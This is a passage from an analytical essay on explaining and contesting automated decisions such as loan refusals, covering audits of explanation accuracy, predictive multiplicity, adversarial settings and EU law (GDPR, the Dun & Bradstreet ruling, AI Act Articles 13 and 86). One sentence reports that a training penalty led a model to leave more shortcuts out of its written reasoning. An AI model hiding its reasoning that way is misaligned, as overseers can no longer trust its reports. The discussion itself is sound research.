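Claims from the same letter tend to be right or wrong together, so the auditor should draw one claim per letter. If each letter contains five claims, a false-claim rate of 1 per cent could mean that nearly 5 per cent of applicants receive at least one false claim. If a language model checks the claims and misses a fifth of the false ones, the auditor needs 373 clean checks instead of 299.

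Someone with access to a loan model could do all this for counterfactuals about it in a few days. NLAs would fail the first part because far more than 1 per cent of the claims in their descriptions are false. If the 299 claims were about what a model intends, nobody could mark them true or false.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

The applicant may want the bank to reverse its decision, not just explain it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this *contestability*: she believes the decision is wrong and needs evidence to challenge it. They distinguish it from *recourse*, in which she accepts the refusal as correct and asks what to change.

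Many scholars expect explanations to supply that evidence when they conflict with common sense. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict, even when common sense is right, establishes only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. If a counterfactual shows a refusal at 29,900 and an approval at 30,000, and the two applicants deserve the same decision, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. A conflict with a LIME explanation establishes even less, because the estimated probability can be wrong near the applicant without any decision being wrong. Common sense can also be wrong, since a bank may properly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an almost identical applicant of 17.

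They propose other evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. One kind is *predictive multiplicity*, which is disagreement among models that the bank had equal reason to choose. Say the bank repeats its training with 100 random seeds, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is right, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are. Either way,

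$$P(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong about her})\ \ge\ \min(0.7,\,0.3)=0.3$$

This is a neat result, but it describes the bank's process better than it describes her case. If her data warrant refusal, the bank was right to refuse her, no matter how many other models disagree. A 70–30 split therefore seems a good reason for a person to review the file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that a decision is correct, because models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

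Wrong data about the applicant are more decisive. Suppose her income is 30,900 but the bank has recorded 29,900. If she can prove the true figure and run the model on it, she can show that the bank's model would approve her. A perfectly faithful explanation of the refusal would have repeated the wrong income. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic.

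The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considers, such as the drafts and version history of a student whom software flags for cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor does not make more wrong decisions on average when it considers additional evidence. Banks have no ideal predictor for whatever evidence an applicant might bring, so in practice the bank and the applicant negotiate over it.

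All of this costs the bank money, because it has to train extra models, answer queries that may reveal trade secrets, and read what people submit. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support a challenge to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

### When the provider wants the reader to lose

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to correct its mistakes, but acknowledge that many real settings aren't like that. Bordt and colleagues start from the opposite case. They call a context *cooperative* when everyone involved shares a goal, as when a company develops a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it. A context is *adversarial* when interests conflict, as when a bank has to explain a refusal to someone who may use the explanation against it.

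In the adversarial case, the bank can choose the explanation method and settings that give the most convenient result, and the applicant can't tell that it did. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases the explanation becomes redundant, and the examiner would do better to test the decisions directly, for example by changing an applicant's gender and running the model again.

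That is a strong argument against using explanations to detect discrimination. It is less convincing for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, because an examiner's report on thousands of decisions won't help her decide. The contexts are also less distinct than the loan example suggests. A bank loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some interest in finding such mistakes, though probably little interest in disclosing them.

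Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) makes nearly the same distinction. Its white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), describes explanation methods as useful for discovery in research and for improving models in industry, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection questionable. Silicon Saxony's *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published* lists among the reasons that explanations can disagree and that people can manipulate them. The white paper is partly for experts implementing the European AI Act, so it may influence the standards as well as the debate.

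### Five positions on what to do

One group of researchers wants to improve post-hoc methods. The most serious obstacle is the negative results of Günther and colleagues, but their positive results for simpler models and stronger guarantees offer a way around it. Better methods are therefore a real option for small models, where a lender could already require a guaranteed closest counterfactual. Nobody knows how to provide such guarantees for large models.

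Cynthia Rudin proposes that people stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. Critics object that this sacrifices accuracy, which in medicine could lead to deaths. Rudin replies that on tabular data with meaningful features the loss is often small or absent, and that when many models perform equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. For loans this reply seems right, and the bank should have to show that its black box predicts repayment better than a readable model. The reply does not apply to language models, which have no readable substitute. A readable model also does not ensure candor, since a bank with a five-line rule can still send a letter that leaves out the lines it would rather not disclose.

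Others would train complex models to be readable, as Dingeto's RECAP does for content that a designer selects. But nobody can list in advance everything worth reading, and training can make a model look more open than it is. At Google, a training penalty accidentally covered written reasoning, and more shortcuts went unmentioned as a result. Supporters can answer that rewarding a model for storing information accessibly is different from penalizing what it writes, and that some uses need only a short list. For example, a regulator could require that a lending model's reliance on age be readable, though this would still need testing after each update.

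A more modest position is to treat every explanation as a hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers did this when NLA descriptions led them to faulty training data, and when a description was false, they lost only the time it took to check it. But the applicant on 29,900 has no other way to check her explanation, and a letter with "this may be untrue" at the bottom would be of little use to her. Defenders of the position could respond that such explanations should go only to people able to test them, but that would leave everyone else's need for an explanation unmet.

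In the most radical proposal, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, nearly fifty researchers argue that trying to explain black boxes to users is paradoxical and that reforming the effort may make the confusion worse (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). If an explanation were completely faithful, they reason, the model would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want domain experts to certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how the systems work internally. They also propose firmer scientific foundations, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical analysis of models that makes no claims about the world. They don't reject explanation tools for debugging.

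The paradox depends on requiring complete faithfulness. "The model approves you at 30,000 and at nothing less" can be entirely true, and can be checked, while leaving most of the model unexplained. The proposal to verify outcomes is harder to carry out because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random share of them to find out, at some cost, and this would test the system better than any heatmap. But knowing how often the bank is wrong would not tell an applicant whether it is wrong about her, which is what she wants to know.

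Rudin's position, combined with the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, looks best for a loan model with twenty columns of data. For large language models, the evidence so far supports using explanations only as hypotheses.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and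 how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" are the closest these rules come to a legal requirement of fidelity, because a plausible account of some other procedure wouldn't satisfy them. The headnote of the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company's explanation must cover any discrepancy between the actual result of the profiling and the one it communicated. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see, so at least someone independent sees the material.

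Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that the GDPR already entitles people to test alternative inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree about those inputs. They base this on the rights to contest a decision and to express one's point of view, and on a recital that calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimize errors. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it is not settled law.

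Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent to the organisations that use them. Bordt and colleagues analysed the draft Act and concluded that it required transparency but not necessarily explanations in the computer science sense.

Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, describes this as the only right of its kind in the Act. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers uses such as credit scoring, hiring and exam monitoring. It reaches somewhat further than the GDPR's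 rule on automated decisions, since it can apply even if a human took part in the decision, but it doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, delayed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not delay Article 86, which therefore falls under the general date of 2 August 2026. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave the same date before the amendment.

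Probably no one can use the right yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Union also kept a transitional rule for systems already in use by then. Read literally, it means the Act will bind a private lender using such a system only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a model in November 2027 might therefore owe nobody an Article 86 explanation unless it significantly changes the design. Whether routine retraining counts as a significant change could matter a great deal.

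None of these provisions sets a minimum fidelity, a maximum rate of false claims or a test that an explanation must pass. European technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the delay among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards continues. A narrower technical standard may contain a threshold, but no finished European standard under the Act does.

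A number alone would not help much, because a provider could raise a fidelity score just by changing what replaces the deleted pixels, as the image tests by Møller and colleagues showed. A limit on false claims would be harder to evade if the standard also specified who draws the sample, from which decisions, and when the result expires.
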